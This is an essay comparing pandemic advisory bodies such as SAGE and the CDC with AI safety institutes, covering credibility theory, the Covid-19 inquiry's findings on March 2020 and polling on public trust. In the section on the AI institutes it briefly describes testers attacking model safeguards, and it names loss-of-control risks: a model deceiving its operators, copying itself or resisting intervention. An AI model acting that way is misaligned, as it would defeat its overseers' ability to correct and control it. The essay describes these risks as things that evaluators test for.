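# What Pandemic Scientific Advisory Committees Teach AI Safety Institutes About Credibility Under Uncertainty

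## What do pandemic advisers and AI safety institutes do, and what makes them credible?

Ministers often have to decide scientific questions they cannot judge themselves, so many governments convene scientific advisory committees to help them. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) defines such a committee broadly, as a group of people with some kind of expertise who give decision-makers advice informed by evidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, these committees and the public health agencies working alongside them advised on lockdowns, masks, school closures and vaccines, often before anyone had good data. AI safety institutes are much newer government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and advise on the risks. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety"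 from their names, but "AI safety institutes" remains the usual term for the group.

Pandemic advisory committees and AI safety institutes both judge fast-moving risks from incomplete evidence, for politicians who have to act anyway. The main difference is that a pandemic committee mostly synthesises evidence that others have gathered, while an AI safety institute mostly produces its own by running tests.

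### The pandemic bodies

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent membership and meets only during a crisis. It advises COBR, the crisis committee chaired by the prime minister or a senior minister. According to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from the London think tank Institute for Government, the government chief scientific adviser picks experts to suit the emergency. Civil servants then prepare the papers and turn the committee's conclusions into briefs for ministers. Before Covid-19, SAGE had advised on swine flu, volcanic ash, the Salisbury nerve-agent poisonings and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire.

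Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Professor Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, ran SAGE during the pandemic. The UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020) describes how it worked. SAGE first met formally on the new virus on 22 January 2020, and after that usually met twice a week. Smaller groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M, with 40 to 45 participants, modelled the epidemic. SPI-B, with 18, studied behaviour, mainly how to get people to keep to social distancing. NERVTAG, a standing group of 16, assessed the virus itself. Each group agreed on its own conclusions and passed them to SAGE, which combined them into unified advice with a description of the uncertainties. Vallance then took that advice to COBR. So experts had usually settled their disagreements twice before ministers heard the advice. Ministers didn't have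 to follow it. According to the explainer, the government "is not beholden to what SAGE says" and also had economic and social factors to weigh.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), whose staff form SAGE's secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this structure was "sound and effective" (GO-Science, 2024). The office could be expected to say so, because it runs the structure. The Inquiry's own report gave scientific advice a separate chapter and set of recommendations (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025).

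An expert agency is a permanent body with its own staff, and it usually speaks to the public directly. Sweden's Public Health Agency is the best-known example from the pandemic. Swedish ministers set an agency's budget and general goals, but the constitution bars them from telling it how to decide an individual case. By custom, they also rely heavily on its expertise. The agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, therefore had an unusually large influence on the national strategy, and they explained it themselves at regular press conferences. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is less independent of politicians, since it is part of the federal health department and the president chooses its director. The CDC tracks outbreaks, runs laboratories and publishes guidance on matters like masks and isolation, most of which is not legally binding.

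Separate standing committees advise on vaccines. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has existed since 1964. It votes in public on who should receive which vaccine, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt the recommendation. On 1 December 2020, it voted 13 to 1 to offer the first Covid-19 vaccines to health workers and residents of long-term care homes. ACIP's job is narrower than SAGE's but has more direct consequences, since insurers and public programmes use its recommendations to decide which vaccines to pay for. The British equivalent, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, has even stronger legal backing. The Institute for Government notes that regulations from 2009 require the health secretary to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its recommendations take effect in England. No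 such duty applies to SAGE's advice.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health, and its constitution requires it to provide "objective and reliable information and advice". It has done this largely by convening many committees, as Gopinathan and colleagues describe. These include permanent expert committees, such as the one that selects essential medicines, panels that write guidelines, and commissions that spend much longer on a broad subject. Another is the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, which has the same acronym, SAGE, as the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. In an outbreak, the director-general also convenes an emergency committee, and declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 on the advice of one. Governments can disregard WHO's recommendations, and many did so during the Covid-19 pandemic.

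Officials set up such committees for strategic reasons as well as to find out what is true. Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior WHO staff, who said that committees also helped with tasks such as building consensus behind a high-level political message. This can be legitimate, because a recommendation that no country supports does little good. But an outsider who reads the advice may not know whether the committee was trying to establish the facts or build support.

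### The AI institutes

The British government founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the OECD, it grew out of a taskforce that had been working since April of that year. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

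The department wanted a state body because the companies that built the most advanced models also ran most of the tests on them, without a common standard, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that a company should not have. To test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know what real help would look like, and much of that is secret.

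In early 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and, according to the OECD, widened its remit to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that the science department would be broken up and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. AISI now says it is part of the Cabinet Office. Two days after that announcement, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)ented a personal link with the pandemic by announcing that Vallance, now Lord Vallance, chairs the prime minister's new AI Taskforce. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, whereas SAGE relied on experts who mostly had other jobs.

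The United States announced its own institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has more broadly adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

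Other countries then set up their own institutes, several on the British model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

These institutes are best known for pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives testers access to a finished or nearly finished version, and they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. They might ask it questions that a virology specialist would find hard, or put it in a simulated computer network to see how far it can break in. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a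 model's full ability with better prompts, extra software tools and repeated attempts, because a model that fails on the first try may well succeed on the tenth. Testers also attack the safeguards, for example by looking for phrasings that get the model to answer a request it should refuse. They then report their findings to the developer and their own government.

In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release and published a report about four weeks after it.

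The founding document listed four areas for AISI's early evaluations: abilities that could help criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The last area covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also warned that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and said AISI would not designate any system as "safe".

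The same document lists policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public as recipients of the results, but AISI is to share its findings "appropriately". Some secrecy is hard to avoid because a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers, so AISI and the companies have to agree case by case on how much to publish.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions, and tests models only when developers agree. This was still true at the end of November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The minister for AI had said in October that the government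 would legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The American institute also began with voluntary agreements, and access and publication were openly disputed in 2026.

AI safety institutes are in a weaker position than the pandemic bodies because an AI company can refuse to let them study its models. SAGE could not make ministers listen, but it did not need a company's permission to study the virus.

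The contrast between synthesising and producing evidence has exceptions on both sides. The CDC collects its own data, and in that respect AISI is more like the CDC than like SAGE. AISI has also synthesised evidence from the start, as secretariat for an international report on the science of AI safety chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

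### Credibility, trust and trustworthiness

A good deal of confusion about pandemic experts comes from treating credibility and trust as the same thing. Credibility is the degree to which an audience takes a body's statements as reliable. Trust also involves depending on the body for something that matters, without being able to check. Someone may accept an agency's count of infections as accurate and still not trust it to speak up if a vaccine turns out to be harmful.

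Credibility and trust describe how an audience regards a body, whereas trustworthiness is whether the body deserves to be believed. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has done much to separate trust from trustworthiness, takes trustworthiness to consist of competence, honesty and reliability. She argues that the aim should be trust in bodies that deserve it, rather than more trust in general, because trust in a dishonest or incompetent body does harm. Opinion surveys, which supply most of the numbers in this field, measure only how the audience regards a body.

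Gopinathan and colleagues faced the same problem. Most earlier research had studied the effect of a committee's design on how people perceive its advice. Gopinathan and colleagues also wanted to know which features make advice good, whatever people think of it, so they replaced the word "credibility" with "quality". I expect perceptions of advice to match its quality in the long run, but a crisis may end before that happens.

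People who cannot follow the science judge its credibility mostly by proxies, according to *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). They look at whether science or interests seemed to drive the process, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Credibility is hard to establish where experts disagree or the uncertainty is large, because opponents of a conclusion will use the uncertainty against it. It also changes as people find out whether the scientists were right. An institute founded in 2023 has only a short record, so it depends more on the other proxies, such as where its staff used to work.

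### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Advice needs more than credibility to be used. In the standard account, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argue that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. An earlier companion paper, from 2002, defines these terms. Information is salient if it bears on a choice somebody faces and arrives in time. It is credible if people see it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if they see the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to the values and concerns of everyone affected.

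The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows that these qualities do not always occur together. Its founders put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries still began to question the process because it included few of their scientists and little of their perspective, which more peer review would not have fixed.

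Each audience also judges credibility for itself. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, the underground water that farmers across the US Great Plains depend on and have been pumping too fast. State officials find an assessment by the state's geological survey credible because good geologists wrote it and others reviewed it. Local landowners may dismiss it because they think the geologists do not know the conditions on their land. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and an agricultural adviser addressed this problem by bringing the sides together to build a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists supplied the modelling and peer review, and local technicians collected readings from wells. Several districts in Texas had no such go-between. In the late 1990s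 they wanted to regulate pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

In this theory, strengthening one attribute can weaken another. Scientists who work closely with decision-makers are more likely to answer the right question but also more likely to look politically biased, while those who keep their distance risk irrelevance. The paper argues that people ignore advice when any attribute falls below a threshold, but it does not say where the thresholds lie and admits it has no formula for balancing the attributes. I think this makes the theory better at explaining failures than at predicting them. The evidence is also qualitative and comes from water, fisheries, farming and climate forecasting, where the parties had years to get used to each other, whereas SAGE had weeks.

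Still, it picks out the right pressures on AISI. In late November 2026, its two directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham had the letter published and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. AISI's closeness to the prime minister made its advice highly relevant, but it also gives sceptics a reason to call that advice political. The AI Security Institute also says that its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access" to how they develop their models. That access should make its findings better,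 but people who distrust the companies may hold it against AISI.

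## What did the official inquiries find about SAGE's advice in early 2020?

Baroness Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE worked well and gave high-quality advice under intense pressure. But the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* found that the UK's four governments repeatedly did "too little, too late".

The verdict on SAGE looks a little generous given the minutes from early 2020. SAGE underestimated how far the virus had spread, and on 13 March, ten days before lockdown, it still saw no strong scientific reason to hurry the main measures. But it had very little test data, and the government had not told it clearly what its advice was supposed to help achieve.

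### January and February

At its first meeting on the virus, on 22 January 2020, SAGE saw "considerable uncertainty" in the data and thought there were almost certainly many more cases than reported, according to the minutes of the *Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020). It also thought the data were too poor to produce a reliable reasonable worst-case scenario, the bad but plausible outcome that planners prepare for.

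The public heard something more reassuring that day. The Health Foundation's *DHSC and PHE release statement on enhanced monitoring of passengers* (2020) shows that the health department and Public Health England, then the public health agency, raised the risk to the UK from "very low" to "low" and described the country as "well prepared for new diseases". The risk in Britain may well have been low that week, but someone who heard only the rating could not have known how poor the data behind it were.

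By 28 January half of China's new cases were outside Wuhan, according to the *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020), and SAGE made the modelling group SPI-M one of its formal sub-groups. The same day, Public Health England wrote a paper on whether people without symptoms could infect others, which the government's list of *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2022) includes under the 4 February meeting. If people who feel well can spread the virus, isolating the sick stops only part of the transmission, and counting the sick misses part of the epidemic. Yet on 13 March SAGE was still asking Public Health England to try to get blood samples from Italy to find out how many infected people had symptoms and how many had none.

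More testing within the UK would have helped. Hallett notes that none of the four nations had the capacity in place for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Public Health England's whole budget for 2019/20 was £287 million, whereas the government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace. With so few tests, decision-makers did not realise how far the virus was spreading undetected, and the health department made things worse with misleading assurances. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, called February 2020 "a lost month". Ireland (2025) reports in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the crisis committee COBR until 2 March.

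### The reversal of 13 to 16 March

In early March SAGE still expected measures to come in gradually. According to the *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), on 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households within one to two weeks, and asking people over 65 or with underlying conditions to keep away from others roughly two weeks after that. On 10 March SAGE considered the UK four to five weeks behind Italy, which had locked down the day before (see *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* for the dates of the European lockdowns). If that had been right, the British lockdown of 23 March, two weeks after Italy's, would have come at an earlier stage of the epidemic.

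Some advisers also worried that people would tire of restrictions and abandon them when they mattered most. Whitty, the chief medical officer, made a version of this argument, which became known as "behavioural fatigue", at a press conference on 12 March. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* reports that Robert West, a member of SAGE's behavioural group SPI-B, later said the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and does not exist in the scientific literature. The Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street also had behavioural teams, and Hallett found that this sometimes left nobody accountable for the advice. According to passages of the Inquiry report quoted by the BBC, containment had already failed by 12 March, and Whitty's preference for waiting "was the wrong approach".

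SAGE met again on 13 March and learned that the figures going into its models were five to seven days old. It concluded that the UK had more cases than it had thought and might be further along the epidemic curve. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) then become hard to follow, and a minister could have quoted the same page to support acting that night or waiting another week. SAGE saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation or the distancing of elderly and vulnerable people. Two paragraphs later, having noted some minor gains from acting early, it supported household isolation "as soon as practically possible".

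SAGE was far more confident that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. It agreed on this unanimously, and called such a peak a "near certainty" in countries like China. China lifted the Wuhan lockdown in April 2020 and had no comparable national wave for well over two years. The prediction also made it look as if suppression would only postpone infections, but postponing an infection could save a life, because there were vaccines by the end of the year.

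The minutes are more cautious about behaviour than the public argument of the day before. SAGE considered the evidence that people tire of quarantine "not strong", though it found the effect intuitive, and advised that difficulty in keeping up a behaviour was no reason to delay a measure the epidemic called for. It also warned that the planned measures might not keep demand within NHS capacity. It therefore asked the modellers to examine tougher measures and say how confident they were in the effects, and asked the NHS to give them its critical care capacity figures. Community testing stopped the same day, to speed up testing in hospitals.

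By 16 March the advice had changed. SAGE had agreed to base its recommendations on the NHS's needs and modelling results, and to set aside the limited evidence on whether the public would comply. COBR heard that day that 35 people had died, with another 20 deaths not yet announced, and that 55 patients were in intensive care. It concluded from a model of NHS capacity that more action was needed. The government then advised people to isolate if they or anyone in their household had symptoms, and asked everyone to keep their distance.

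Better data explain part of this reversal, but the criterion for judging the measures had also changed. On 13 March SAGE was judging their timing by its effect on the shape of the epidemic curve, and thought a few days made little difference. The same measures looked inadequate when judged against the number of intensive care beds.

For another week the restrictions were mostly advice. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that on 22 March the mayor of London warned that people found the messages unclear or were ignoring them, and that local shopping areas had been busy all weekend. Johnson announced the lockdown on television the next evening to 27 million viewers.

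### What one week of delay cost

An epidemic that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(7/*d*) in a week. Infections therefore grow about 3.4-fold in a week if they double every four days, and about 5-fold if they double every three.

By the same calculation, figures that are five days old are too low by a factor of about 2.4 if cases double every four days, and week-old figures are too low by a factor of 5 if cases double every three days. The lag that SAGE discovered on 13 March could therefore explain much of the gap the Inquiry found between true cases and earlier estimates, which were several times too low. Johnson needed to understand this arithmetic, but Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes on 22 July that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

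If lockdown had started when infections were 3.4 to 5 times lower, and everything afterwards had gone the same way, there would have been 70 to 80% fewer deaths. The Inquiry gives a smaller reduction of 48% in England up to 1 July 2020, or about 23,000 fewer deaths. One likely reason for the difference is that the growth in infections had already slowed. SAGE had noted on 13 March that some people were already distancing without government instruction.

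The 48% comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths, hospital admissions and test results from England's seven NHS regions, then ran it again with restrictions a week earlier. The published model estimated about 48,600 first-wave deaths with the actual timing and 25,600 with the earlier restrictions, and the Inquiry subtracted one from the other to get 23,000. The 95% range for the second estimate was 15,900 to 38,400, so if the model's assumptions are right, acting a week earlier could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

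The Inquiry's executive summary left out all of this uncertainty and stated that modelling had "established" the reduction. Humpherson (2026), writing for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK*, told the Inquiry that the wording overstated confidence in the figure and could mislead the public. He had also checked with Ferguson which measures the model had brought forward. The Inquiry had presented the 23,000 as the effect of an earlier mandatory lockdown, but the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

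In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have". He stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence. On which measures the model had moved earlier, he replied that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position". That answer is weak, because the figure describes starting voluntary measures on 9 March and locking down a week later, which is a different policy from locking down on 16 March after doing very little.

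Other critics doubt the model itself. The statistician Simon Wood and his colleague Ernst Wit re-examined it and pointed out that even its simplest version tracks 684 states in each region, which introduces many assumptions that are hard to check. In their version, infections were already falling before the first lockdown began. In the Spectator, Wood called the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable". Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled history.

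Wood's argument is serious, but it mostly concerns whether the lockdown had to be compulsory. If voluntary measures were enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, then starting them a week earlier would still have saved lives. Hallett partly agrees, since she found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The claim that the delay caused many deaths is much more secure than any particular estimate of how many.

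### What did ministers want?

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett concluded that it needed no fundamental change, but she wanted its minutes to show how confident the group was and why it was uncertain, which they had done only occasionally. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have labelled its views as high or low confidence "from the beginning".

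Her more important criticism was of the government. Participants did not always understand what ministers were trying to achieve or which options they had ruled out, and this made the scientists cautious about what they modelled. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdown in detail because it was not clear to him that such radical measures "were politically acceptable". As a result, the group did not spend enough time in early March on the policy that ministers adopted a few weeks later.

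Some of the questions that officials sent to SAGE were too detailed for the evidence to answer, and others were too vague to be useful. Vallance and Whitty also carefully avoided telling SAGE what ministers had discussed, which protected the scientists from political influence but left them unsure what happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

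The government was able to set clear objectives for some of its policies. In *Decision making in a crisis*, an early study of the response, the Institute for Government criticised the lack of a long-term strategy but praised the chancellor's economic support schemes, partly because their objectives were clear.

Hallett wants governments to give advisers a better understanding of their strategy and objectives. She also lists the absence of stated "red lines" as part of the problem, but her own evidence suggests the opposite. If ministers had announced in February that they had ruled out lockdown, the modellers might have studied it even less. Scientists need to know the government's aim, such as keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, but it is less clear that they should know which measures it dislikes.

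An earlier report by the House of Commons health and science committees, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (October 2021), was much harder on the scientists. It called the early response "one of the most important public health failures" in the country's history. It found that ministers had followed official scientific advice in taking a gradual approach, and it blamed both ministers and their advisers, including for a degree of groupthink. The two inquiries disagree less about the facts than about what to emphasise. Hallett largely praised how SAGE produced advice over two years, while the MPs gave more weight to what it advised in the weeks when the advice mattered most.

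In a closing submission to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the chief scientific adviser argued that nobody had shown the Inquiry a convincing alternative to SAGE. The submission also argued that many of the criticisms came from misunderstanding SAGE's role, which was to advise while elected politicians balanced the competing considerations. This is a fair account of who decides, but advisers can stay within their role and still be wrong, so it doesn't settle whether the advice of 13 March was good.

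In its response to the Module 2 report, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. The Government Office for Science will update its register of experts and try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as it can. The finding about objectives got less attention. The response concentrates on the report's formal recommendations, and none of the five on scientific advice is for ministers to state their aims. The government passed the report's other findings to its policy teams "for consideration".

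### "Following the science"

Ministers obscured the lack of objectives by using some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020.

The minutes of 13 March show why the phrase could not have been accurate. SAGE had found no strong scientific grounds for acting sooner or later, so the government had no scientific recommendation to follow on timing. Somebody had to decide how many deaths, closed businesses and missed school days to accept, and how much risk to take with the hospitals. Johnson told the Inquiry that he saw the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on 28 February, because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas for elected politicians. The government continued to use the phrase after that conversation.

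The phrase "following the science" was convenient for ministers. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called it a "shield" for politicians who did not want to be seen making unpopular decisions. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister at the time, described it as "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". But it also weakened ministers' position, because they had tied their decisions to advice that was bound to change as evidence came in. When policy changed, people were confused about why, and ministers had not explained the other considerations that might have made sense of the change.

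The scientists stood beside ministers at press conferences where nobody represented the economic advice, and for the first two months the public could not read SAGE's minutes to see what it had recommended. People who hated the restrictions could reasonably conclude that the scientists had imposed them. Hallett thinks the phrase "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received. Vallance now considers it a poor choice of words because it "elided the advice with the policy".

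Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem with the phrase, since scientists gave advice and politicians considered it before deciding. That may be how it looked to those involved, but the public saw only the press conferences. Hallett prefers "informed by the science", though she admits that it still leaves out the other things ministers have to weigh. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, did better at a briefing on 23 April 2020, when she told people that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements.

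### Has any government told its AI institute how much risk it will accept?

No government appears to have set a level of AI risk at which it would act, at least in public. AISI's founding document does not set one. AI companies have come closer. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define which risks from their own models they would consider intolerable. An AI safety institute that tests a model against those definitions is working to the developer's objective because its own government has not given it one.

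This matters most when the results are middling. Suppose testers find that biology students complete half the steps of a dangerous procedure with a model's help, and only a quarter without it. Whether that justifies delaying the model depends on how much extra danger the country will accept in exchange for the model's benefits, and the testers have no special expertise in that. Like Edmunds's group, they may also neglect options they assume ministers would never accept, such as asking a company to hold back a release.

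In March 2020, the obvious limit was the number of patients that intensive care could take. AI has no equivalent, so ministers would have to choose a limit themselves and defend it in public.

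## Did the public lose trust in pandemic experts, and why?

Americans' confidence in scientists fell by about ten points during the pandemic and has changed little since. Their trust in the CDC fell much further, first among Republicans and later among Democrats. In Britain, politicians lost more trust than scientists did.

Experts made mistakes during the pandemic, but there is little causal evidence that those mistakes reduced public trust in them. There is better evidence that political leaders did.

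### Scientists and doctors in the United States

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2016 how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". In January 2019, 86% had a great deal or a fair amount. The figure was 87% in April 2020, 84% that November and 77% in December 2021. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that it was 77% again in October 2025. Pew surveyed 5,111 adults in that latest round and asked about half of them this question.

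The decline looks less severe from an earlier starting point. The full results from the Pew Research Center (2026) show that only 76% had this much confidence in scientists in spring 2016, so scientists are roughly back where they were four years before the pandemic. Confidence in elected officials also fell, from 36% to 24% between April 2020 and December 2021, which was a larger fall than scientists had and started from a much lower level.

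The trend in confidence also differed by party. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021. Among Democrats it has stayed between 86% and 91% since 2019. Republicans and Republican leaners make up about 46% of Pew's sample, so their 22-point fall lowers the national figure by about 10 points (0.46 × 22), which accounts for the entire national decline.

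The COVID States Project, a survey run by several American universities, found a much steeper fall in trust in doctors. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) analysed 582,634 responses from 443,455 people. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell in every demographic group the paper examined.

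The project's results differ from Pew's partly because they count only the top answer. In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% of the project's respondents trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot", but another 47% trusted them "some". The share of Pew respondents with "a great deal" of confidence in medical scientists also fell steeply, from 43% in April 2020 to 29% in December 2021. Many people seem to have moved from strong to moderate trust, and a series that combines the two does not show this shift.

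The COVID States question also changed. Until August 2022 it asked whether physicians and hospitals would "do the right thing" about the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards whether they would "do what is right" in general. Perlis and colleagues gave both versions to 4,001 people and found a strong correlation between the answers (0.76). This suggests that the two versions rank people similarly by trust, but not that they produce the same average. The respondents were also volunteers from commercial online panels rather than a random sample. Still, trust was falling both before and after the change, so the decline is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

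Some of the loss of trust may have had little to do with pandemic advice. Perlis and colleagues looked at 200 explanations from people with low trust and used a language model to sort the explanations by theme. The most common complaint, at 35%, was that doctors and hospitals put money before patients, followed by poor or negligent care at 27.5%.

### The CDC

Early in the pandemic, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC, according to the president of the pollster KFF, quoted in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. Republican trust then fell sharply. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans who rated the agency's performance as excellent or good in Gallup polls fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. The share among all Americans fell from 64% to 40% and stayed there until 2024.

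Trust in the CDC then collapsed among Democrats as well. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in early 2025, replaced much of the agency's leadership and cut back its routine vaccine recommendations. In Gallup polls, the share of Democrats who rated the CDC's work excellent or good fell from 65% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, while the share of Republicans who did so rose from 19% to 32% over the two years. Among all adults, the share is now 26%, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2003.

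Other recent polls give figures about twice as high. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew poll that asked generally whether people view the agency favourably. KFF (2026) asked about vaccine information, and de Beaumont's *Trust in CDC falls* describes a poll with Harvard about health recommendations.

| Pollster and date (2026) | What people judged | Positive answers | Reported by |
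|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1–17 September | The CDC's performance | 26% excellent or good | Adkins |
| Pew, 28 September–4 October | The CDC in general | 47% favourable | Atske |
| KFF, 13–20 January | Its reliability on vaccines | 47% a great deal or fair amount of trust | KFF |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, 19 March–1 April | Its health recommendations | 50% trust them somewhat or a great deal | de Beaumont |

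The 21-point gap between Gallup and Pew probably comes from their different questions rather than a real change in opinion, because they interviewed people within weeks of each other. Someone can think well of the CDC as an institution and still think it is doing a bad job this year.

The wording of the poll questions matters even more for tracing the decline. From 2022 to 2025, trust in the CDC's recommendations stayed at around 75% in the Harvard series, while Gallup's ratings of the agency were mostly near 40%. Gallup's ratings alone would suggest that the pandemic had wrecked the CDC's reputation, but the Harvard series suggests that most people still trusted its advice until 2025. Both can be right, because "somewhat" trusting a recommendation is a lower bar than rating an agency's performance "excellent or good".

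Americans also distinguish between an agency's staff and the people in charge. In a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found significantly more confidence in career scientists at health agencies such as the CDC than in the agencies' leaders (*Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*). Newhouse (2026), in *Trust in government is sinking*, reports a similar pattern for government as a whole, with a record 65% of Americans considering most civil servants competent even as their trust in government falls.

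### Britain, Sweden and the rest of the world

In the 2023 Ipsos Veracity Index, about three quarters of Britons said they trusted scientists to tell the truth. Only 9% said the same of politicians, the lowest figure for politicians since the series began in 1983.

In its British Social Attitudes survey, the National Centre for Social Research asks how often people trust governments of any party to put the nation's needs above their own party's interests. In 2023, 45% said "almost never", 22 percentage points more than in 2020. The 2023 survey followed the Downing Street lockdown parties, three changes of prime minister since 2019 and a sharp rise in the cost of living, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole change to the pandemic, let alone to SAGE.

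The Public Health Agency was the public face of Sweden's response, so its ratings are a more direct measure of trust in the experts. An Ipsos poll for Dagens Nyheter found that the share of Swedes with high confidence in the agency fell from 68% in October 2020 to 52% in December, during the second wave. Confidence in Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, fell from 72% to 59%. Most Swedes still trusted both, but the agency's independence from ministers had not prevented the decline.

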